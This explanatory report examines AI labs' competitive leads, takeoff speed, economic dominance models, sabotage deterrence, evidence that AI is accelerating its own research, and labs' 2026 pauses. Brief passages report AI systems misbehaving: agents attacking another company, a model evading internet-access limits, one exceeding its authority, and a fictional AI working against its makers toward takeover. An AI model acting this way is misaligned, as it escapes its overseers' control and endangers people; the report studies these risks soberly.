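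A leading developer could gain power through persuasion, without defeating anyone. If its AI advised many voters and officials, the developer might be able to steer their values, which is one way Bostrom's singleton could form. Persuasion could also weaken deterrence. Winter-Levy described confrontations between nuclear powers as contests of nerve, in which the side willing to run the greater risk tends to prevail. An AI that made a rival's leaders less willing to take that risk could win concessions even if the rival's missiles were intact. An adversary might also manipulate the AI systems that advise a military.

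To gain control of a state through persuasion, a lab would have to persuade many people with different interests, some of them watching for manipulation. A rival government can block a foreign lab's products, and people can get opposing arguments from competing labs' systems. Persuasion would probably be less useful to a lab that is slightly ahead than to one whose system has no comparable competitor, because people who consult several systems of similar quality can compare their advice.

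### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 July 1945, about four years before the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. This monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason was that the United States had few bombs and no easy way to deliver them. Most had a yield of around 20 kilotons, and as late as 1948 there were fewer than 100. Slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet jet fighters. The country could not mass-produce nuclear weapons until after 1950, when its four-year monopoly had already ended.

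American leaders also held back for political reasons, which Bostrom had cited too. Winter-Levy said they did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Since both the shortage of bombs and these political concerns discouraged an attack, we can't tell from this case whether a country with the same monopoly and thousands of bombs would have held back.

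The comparison with AI is weakest on production. Once a lab has trained a model, it can run copies on every suitable chip it controls, so an advantage in cyberattack or persuasion could take effect much sooner than an advantage in bombs. The American experience is a better guide to new weapons designed with AI, because the lab still has to get them built. Unlike bombs, AI may also help to build its successors, so a lead in AI could widen in a way that the American lead did not.

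Domination is also harder now because several states have nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none until the end of the American monopoly. But the political restraint of the 1940s might not apply to AI. American leaders were considering an attack that would have killed vast numbers of people. A leader in AI that could disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone might feel less need to hold back.

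### When an economic lead compounds

A leader might also gain lasting power by becoming much richer than its rivals. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a form of competition in which an early lead compounds, widening the income gap until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter. The leader need not intend to dominate anyone. If its income were 100 times the follower's and it invested 10% of that in AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware every year.

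Sytsma's model compares two economies. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of AI technology (*x*), the use of AI across the economy (*z*), AI hardware (*h*) and income (*y*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two are equal and 1 means that the leader is ahead by a factor of 2.7. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, the gaps change each year by

change in *x* = *a* × *x* + *p* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

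change in *z* = *b* × *z* + *k* × *x* − *d* × (any excess of *z* over *h*)

change in *h* = *c* × *h* + *m* × *y*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the effects of each gap on its own growth. If *a* is negative, the technology gap tends to close as the follower learns from the leader; at −0.14, it halves in five years. The other letters are the effects of one gap on another. Using AI more widely produces experience that improves it (*p*), better AI spreads faster through the economy (*k*), and a richer economy invests more in hardware (*m*). A shortage of hardware holds back the use of AI (*d*). The leader also gets a head start in all three areas that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.

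An early lead can compound in three ways. The most direct is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion, in which *a* is positive because better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower. If *a* is negative but hardware is plentiful, the lead compounds when

*p* × *k* > *a* × *b*

Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so that either gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. Their product is 0.04. If *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.2, the left side is 0.06 and the gap widens, though eventually by only about 4.5% a year. If hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of it, use more AI and learn from the experience. In that case, with fast investment, the lead compounds when

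*p* × *m* > *a* × (*c* + *m*)

With *a* and *c* at −0.2 and *m* at 0.1, *p* has to be above 0.2. So an economy can pull away even when its technology leaks to rivals, as long as it learns quickly from use and keeps investing.

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew most of them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 cases, each covering 20 years. The table shows the share of cases in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, depending on how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

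| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The two economies converged again in about a fifth of all cases. In the remaining cases, the gap was widening but had not reached a factor of 100, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. When the leader did reach 100 times the follower's income, it took a median of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

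Making the head start eight times as long raised the share of extreme outcomes by 16 to 20 percentage points, but the sign of *a* mattered far more. The leader became 100 times as rich in 2,024 cases, and *a* was positive in 1,942 of them. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of all cases. So the leader became 100 times as rich in about 78% of the cases with a positive *a* and about 5% of the others. The percentages in the table therefore depend heavily on the range chosen for *a* and are not estimates of how likely economic dominance is.

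The top of that range is also uncertain. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and used a factor of four. If half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and a quarter of the gain stays out of rivals' reach, the gap would grow by a fixed amount of about 0.5 a year. In the model, however, *a* multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the leader is ahead by a factor of 2.7. Beyond that, the gap grows faster in the model than the estimate implies, so the most extreme cases are probably too extreme.

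Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and investment prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Strong limits on the spread of the leader's AI to other countries prevented it in 19% of the cases without an intelligence explosion and 1% of the cases with one. Earlier action worked better, but even at its best, the strongest package prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the cases with an intelligence explosion.

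Sytsma leaves open whether a rich leader would gain military or political control, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under its operators' control. The model also describes whole economies, which are much larger than a lab. Much of the income from a lab's AI would go to customers, suppliers and governments, and if the lab sold access abroad, the follower's economy would benefit too. To gain decisive power through wealth, a lab would have to keep a much larger share of that income than companies usually can.

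### Sabotage and pre-emption

Rivals that expect to be dominated have reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build AI capable of dominating others can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and the threat may keep every state from trying. The rivals' options range from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

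Sabotage can end a lab's lead even if the lab keeps all its knowledge. An attack that stopped its work for four months would erase a four-month lead, however wide the capability gap. Another lab in the same country might then move ahead. A foreign state that attacked only a careful leader could put a careless lab in front, so it would have reason to attack both.

Theft could shorten the lead too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while only the top level would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. Katzke and Futerman argue that foreign states may keep pace with the leader if they can steal its work, and may attack if they can't. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is only weak evidence of what governments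 would do, because the players didn't face the consequences of a real war.

The threat of sabotage may not be stable. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leading project could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses, until missiles were the only threat left. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. Better algorithms and distributed training could also leave attackers without a single large target.

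Deterrence works only if rivals can notice the danger and act in time. A government that needs six months to detect a breakthrough, agree on a response and carry it out cannot stop a lab that needs four months to make its advantage permanent. If the government expects to be too slow, it has reason to strike earlier and on weaker evidence, perhaps before the lab's lead is large enough to justify an attack.

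## How large are the leads today, and is AI speeding up its own development?

The only exact way to measure a lab's lead is to wait and see how long its rivals take to catch up. Test scores and release dates show how long rivals took to catch up in the past. By these measures, the leading American labs have been weeks or a few months apart since mid-2025, and the leading Chinese labs have been roughly five to nine months behind them.

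### Leads on public tests

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The table lists each model that set a new high among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic releases from August 2025 to April 2026, with its Epoch AI score.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
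| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the lead from each other four times between November and March. Several of the gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.4 to 164.9, covers every score in the table from February to April, so some of the lead changes may be noise.

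Leads can also be measured in time, using release dates. Google DeepMind reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. OpenAI passed that score after 23 days, and Anthropic passed it after 79 days with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 had stayed ahead for longer, as Google DeepMind took 103 days to pass it. Six days after that, Anthropic came within about 0.1 points of GPT-5's score.

These gaps of three to sixteen weeks fit Dario Amodei's statement in November 2026 that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also put them 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs. Amodei runs one of the American labs and wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China, so his estimate of the lead over Chinese labs needs an outside check.

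OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the Chinese lab Moonshot passed o3's Epoch score a little over nine months later with Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, passed GPT-5 a little over eight months after GPT-5 came out. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), reached GPT-5's level in the same month as Kimi K2.6.

The lag is shorter when counted back from Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. Scores rise in jumps, and a new model usually scores higher than the one it catches up to, so the lag looks longer when counted forward from the leader's release than when counted back from the follower's.

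The same problem affects estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points. But at the index's usual rate of about 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points would amount to more than six months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag largely cover the same labs.

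In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" on model intelligence. An essay in the ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accused the company of asserting opinions about this contest with unfounded confidence. Epoch's scores roughly support Anthropic on how far behind the Chinese models are, but they don't settle whether its policy advice is right.

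### What public scores miss

Companies use their newest models internally before the public can test them. Anthropic had three such models in autumn 2026, which it described to outside reviewers as Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. None of them was public in early November, so the company's released models showed where it had been months earlier.

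Unreleased models can make a lead estimated from public scores too small or too large. If every lab held its models back for three months, the delays would cancel out and the estimate would still be right. If only the leader did so, its real lead would be three months longer than the estimate.

The size of an unreleased model's lead can be hard to judge, even for people with access to it. Anthropic described one such model, Model 2, in an August risk report. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's own version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Zvi suspected that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal research and had not given it the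 usual range of general skills. The researcher test may matter more than the index for predicting who will make the next advance.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which makes its scores overstate how well it does other work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with little computing power can compete, warns that this is more likely with distilled models. For instance, the "mini" versions of OpenAI's models often do worse than the originals on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. If followers distil more than leaders do, a four-month lag on tests could be longer in practice.

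Finally, two labs with the same score may have very different amounts of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent more than Anthropic. With ten times the chips, a lab can run many more experiments and many more copies of its best model. So a follower that matches the leader's score today might fall behind again next year.

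### How followers keep up

The lag has stayed fairly steady despite this tenfold difference in spending, which suggests that followers gain a lot from the leaders' work. Followers can copy methods, hire people who know them, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Other groups can copy an AI advance quickly. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power to train R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

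But a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could get everything they needed by copying.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, but they move both to and from the leading labs. Richer labs can pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves probably help everyone's research, and it isn't clear that they help followers more than leaders.

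Distillation favours followers most, because they learn from a model the leader has already paid to develop. A developer needs only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. The Epoch essay estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad capabilities severalfold.

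The gains from distillation are smaller when the student model is smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1%, and one with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters scored 33.8%. Leaders can also keep their best models for themselves or for chosen customers, as Anthropic was doing with Models 2 to 4, which leaves followers with only older models to learn from.

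There is little public evidence on how much followers gain from theft. AI companies' security would probably not stop a determined operation by a powerful state, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued, but a successful theft might never become public. If a follower suddenly caught up, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had stolen a method or found it independently.

Epoch's essay concludes that labs with a tenth of the computing power probably can't fully keep up, because the leaders can use most of the same tricks. By the essay's own account, the evidence for this is limited, and a breakthrough like reasoning models could change the conclusion. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale, while export controls and weaker domestic chip production hold back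 Chinese labs. Those labs can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and China may eventually catch up in making them. The essay's forecast is therefore much less certain beyond the next two or three years.

The leaders take spillover seriously. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version of an outside review of how AI was speeding up its research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it would have had reason to keep such details secret anyway.

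### Is progress speeding up?

Evidence that AI is improving faster than before doesn't establish that AI itself is the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which people invented, so it doesn't show that AI systems were improving AI.

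A single strong model can also look like a new trend. Anthropic's version of the index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the trend. Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Mythos result might be a fluke, and that progress looked normal on another measure, the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

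Most of the evidence about the cause comes from Anthropic. The table shows Anthropic's own figures beside those of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
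| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic staff |
| Pace of progress, reported with Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times | Anthropic |
| Pace of progress, reported later with Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Pace of progress since October 2025, on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
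| Pace of progress, overall judgement, October 2026 | about 2 times | METR |

The numbers are larger for people's work than for how fast the models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Code is also only part of research. If programming took 60% of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole job would go only 2.1 times as fast.

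Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a similar figure with a longer argument. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding tools alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with him, and AI may be writing more lines of code for the same job, which would make each line worth less. A lab's rate of progress can also increase less than its researchers' productivity does, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

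Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It added that people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds up their work, and it criticised the report for neglecting the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The 12-fold figure comes from Slack polls of staff, which METR also considered very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

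Anthropic's 26% figure comes from its R&D Automation Index. The share rose very quickly from below 1% in February, but the model that rates the work may overrate work done by related models. AI that "leads" the work still does so under human supervision. In September, Anthropic said it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

### The outside estimate of November 2026

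METR's investigation came closest to testing Anthropic's claims. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They also interviewed about 15 staff and published their report on 5 November.

METR's main test found that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate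 covers well-specified tasks, where people can easily tell whether the answer is right.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and estimated the share at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. At that share, AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is less than the doubling Anthropic said it had not found, so the two conclusions are closer than they look. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from researchers using AI as an assistant, not from AI working alone.

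The estimate may be too high, because AI may be improving faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on other tasks, and because unusually slow progress before October 2025 may make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It could also be too low if AI is starting to take over more of the research than past scores reflect. The apparent acceleration depends heavily on unreleased systems. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump on an otherwise steady trend.

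Outsiders can't check most of the work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and its staff disagreed about some of the evidence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for these reviews, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

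Some details make the doubling more believable. Anthropic had a stake in the report's findings, but McCandlish, who leads much of its safety work, agreed only that AI was speeding up its research and said it was hard to tell by how much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR's researchers had not expected a large speed-up, according to Zvi. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

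### Can the speed-up feed itself?

A lab that doubles its pace once is still a long way from an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's help with research was still below the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. METR's result is compatible with that estimate, because AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace while the company kept adding computing power, and the pace could level off if it stopped.

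METR looked for limits that might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence of important ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. That counts against the objection that research labour is useless without more chips, at least over that period. But METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the review and said it was not confident. Anthropic also removed the analysis of these limits from the public version.

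Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The forecasts for Anthropic depend on the remaining tasks being about as easy to automate as those AI has already taken over, but the hardest ones probably won't be. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

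### Late 2026 on the grid

The leading American labs belong in the small-lead row of the grid of lead against takeoff speed. Their public models are weeks or a few months apart, and their unreleased models would have to differ by most of a year to move them out of that row. The gap between American and Chinese labs is harder to place because, at 5 to 12 months, it falls between "a few months" and "a year or more".

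It is much less certain which column applies, since nobody has shown that takeoff has started. A lab that makes two years of progress in one year would still need years to get far beyond human level if it stayed at that pace, so late 2026 would be nearer the slow column. It would be nearer the fast column if AI did most of the research and METR was right that no serious limit is close.

The row could also change if only one lab speeds up. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and its rival continues at the old pace. If the leader moves at twice that pace, its lead grows to a year in nine months. At METR's low figure of 1.3 times, it takes two and a half years, and at its high figure of 3 times, it takes four and a half months.

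METR studied only Anthropic, so comparable figures for its rivals are missing, but OpenAI shows some sign of having sped up too. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points on Epoch's index between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, then less than five months to gain about 9 more with GPT-6 Astra. Two steps are too few to establish a trend, especially when the uncertainty in each score is as large as the steps. If both companies have doubled their pace, a three-month lead between them now covers as much progress as a six-month lead did in 2025.

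## What can a careful lab do with a lead, and have labs done it?

A lab that is ahead can stop for a while and still be ahead when it starts again. If it leads its nearest rival by *L* months and stops for *D* months, it has *L* − *D* months left. A six-week delay cuts a four-month lead to two and a half months, and a four-month delay lets the rival catch up. During the delay, the lab's staff can test a new system, repair it or guard it better against theft while no competitor has anything as capable.

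The delay also postpones the day when anyone at all has such a system:

postponement = the smaller of *D* and *L*

If the lab with a four-month lead waits six months, the last two months only keep its own version out of use. How long a lab can postpone the danger depends on its nearest rival, so a lab that is a year ahead of four competitors and a month ahead of a fifth can postpone it by one month.

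A lab in second place can't postpone it except by influencing the leader. Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included that remark in a list of complaints about the company, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The remark is right about postponement, but a lab in second place can still make its own systems safe.

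A lead therefore gives a lab an opportunity, and the lab's culture determines whether the lab takes it. A careless lab with the same four months would probably use them to develop its next model or win customers.

### Ways to spend a lead

Few delays are a complete stop. A lab that keeps working at a fraction *s* of its usual speed for *D* months loses

lead lost = (1 − *s*) × *D*

so six weeks at two-thirds speed cost two weeks. Rivals that depend on the leader's published methods, or on distilling its models, may slow down too if the leader gives them less to copy. The lab then loses even less.

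How much a lab gives up also depends on what it holds back. A lab that keeps a finished model from the public can still use it for its own research. It loses sales, and eventually the chips those sales would have paid for, but its capability lead may grow, since rivals can't distil a model without access to it. A lab that delays training its next model gives up capability directly.

The lab also has to decide when to use its lead. Amodei (2026) recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because it was unclear what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Slowing down to study their dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. By that reasoning, a careful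 lab should save its lead until its models behave like the ones it is worried about.

Waiting too long to use a lead is also risky. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered what democracies could do if they had more chips than their adversaries. They could use as much computing power for capability as their adversaries do and put the rest into safety. But he expects that once AI does all AI research, progress will be so fast that cutting the computing power for capability five- or tenfold would not gain much calendar time. He concluded that more chips would probably allow only a moderate slowdown. A lab that waits could also lose its lead to theft before using any of it.

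### What the time might buy

In a reply to Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 40% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) takes over, or perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead. He thought a lead of two or three years, used well, would make the risk substantially lower, but he gave no figure and did not expect any lab to have such a lead.

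These are one researcher's judgements, not derived from a model. The difference between 40% and 20% does not reflect the three months alone, because the 20% also assumes that Anthropic is in front. Greenblatt called that case optimistic for Anthropic and still considered the risk high.

He cares about time because he doubts that today's methods would control systems far more capable than people. As he understands it, AI companies mainly hope that AI will do much of the safety research along the way. A lab with a lead could let its AI finish that research before the lab trained anything stronger. AI systems might do a great deal of work in three months, but people would have only the same three months to check it.

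Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, and no single American lab could provide that much time, since the leading labs are weeks or a few months apart. A lab that used all of a three-month lead would provide between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

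A lab may also refuse to slow down, even with a lead, because it distrusts its rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley explained Anthropic's position with two illustrative numbers. If the lab thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds very capable AI quickly, and only 60% when someone else does, it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

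Using the same numbers, suppose a shorter delay reduces the lab's chance of getting there first from 70% to 50%. Without the delay, the chance of a good outcome is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60%, or 74%. With it, the chance of a good outcome if the lab gets there first has to rise from 80% to 88% just to keep the total at 74%. If the lab thought its rivals had an 80% chance too, any improvement in its own would justify the delay. So a lab has more reason to hold on to its lead if it considers itself much safer than its competitors, which a careless lab can believe as easily as a careful one.

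*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast of a fast takeoff by Kokotajlo and four co-writers, tells the best-known story about this choice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that does most of its research. In late 2027 the staff find signs that the AI is working against them, while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep racing or slow down, and the story has an ending for each choice. If the committee races, the AI designs a successor to serve its own goals, and AI systems later kill almost everyone. If it slows down, the company brings in outside researchers, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and ends up with AI that obeys the committee.

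Both endings start from the same lead and the same speed of progress, so the committee's choice decides the outcome. But Kokotajlo and his co-writers also chose what followed from each decision, so the story illustrates their judgement and does not test it. In the slower ending, the US government also gives OpenBrain much of the computing power of trailing American companies. The careful choice works partly because the state enlarges the lead, which a lab's culture could not do alone. The writers did not present that ending as a recommendation.

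### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down what they would do if a competitor came close or moved ahead. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

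If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader would gain time, because one of its nearest rivals would stop competing. If OpenAI and the leader were the two front-runners, *L* would then be the leader's distance from the third lab. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, which suggests that neither was assisting the other.

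OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, covers the case where a careless rival has caught up. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

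This clause makes most sense for dangers that one careless lab can cause alone. If anyone can already buy a tool for breaking into computers, a second company that withholds a similar tool protects few people. The case for the clause is weaker for loss of control, because every lab that runs an unsafe system adds a separate chance of disaster. If two labs each have an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%.

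Anthropic's promise was originally the firmest. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, it committed to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By October 2024, the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer passed the same danger threshold. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

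This condition follows from the fact that a lab with no lead can't postpone anything. It also means that if two labs a few weeks apart had the same clause, each could carry on with a system it would have held back if it were well ahead. Calvin listed the change among his complaints, and Amodei answered that the company needed the flexibility.

Company leaders have also made promises that don't mention rivals. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and wrote in November that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei gave no reason to think he would notice if he were wrong. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that their company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. They set no threshold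 or timetable.

If a company's promise depends on its own beliefs, it is hard for outsiders to tell when it has been broken. The company's conduct is better evidence, and there was an unusual amount of it in 2026.

### What labs held back in 2026

| When | Lab | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | Danger of cyberattacks |
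| August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Rogue agents |
| From September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | An internal model had evaded limits on internet access |
| Late September to mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, which it replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authority |
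| November to at least January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Alignment and protection against theft |

Mythos is the clearest case of a lab holding back a product that was ready to sell. Anthropic had models of this class in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said many companies had used the time to secure their systems. However, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches.

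In October, Anthropic said that in its own tests GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, which suggests that the four months of restricted access took up roughly half of its lead over Chinese developers in this skill. American rivals were probably closer behind.

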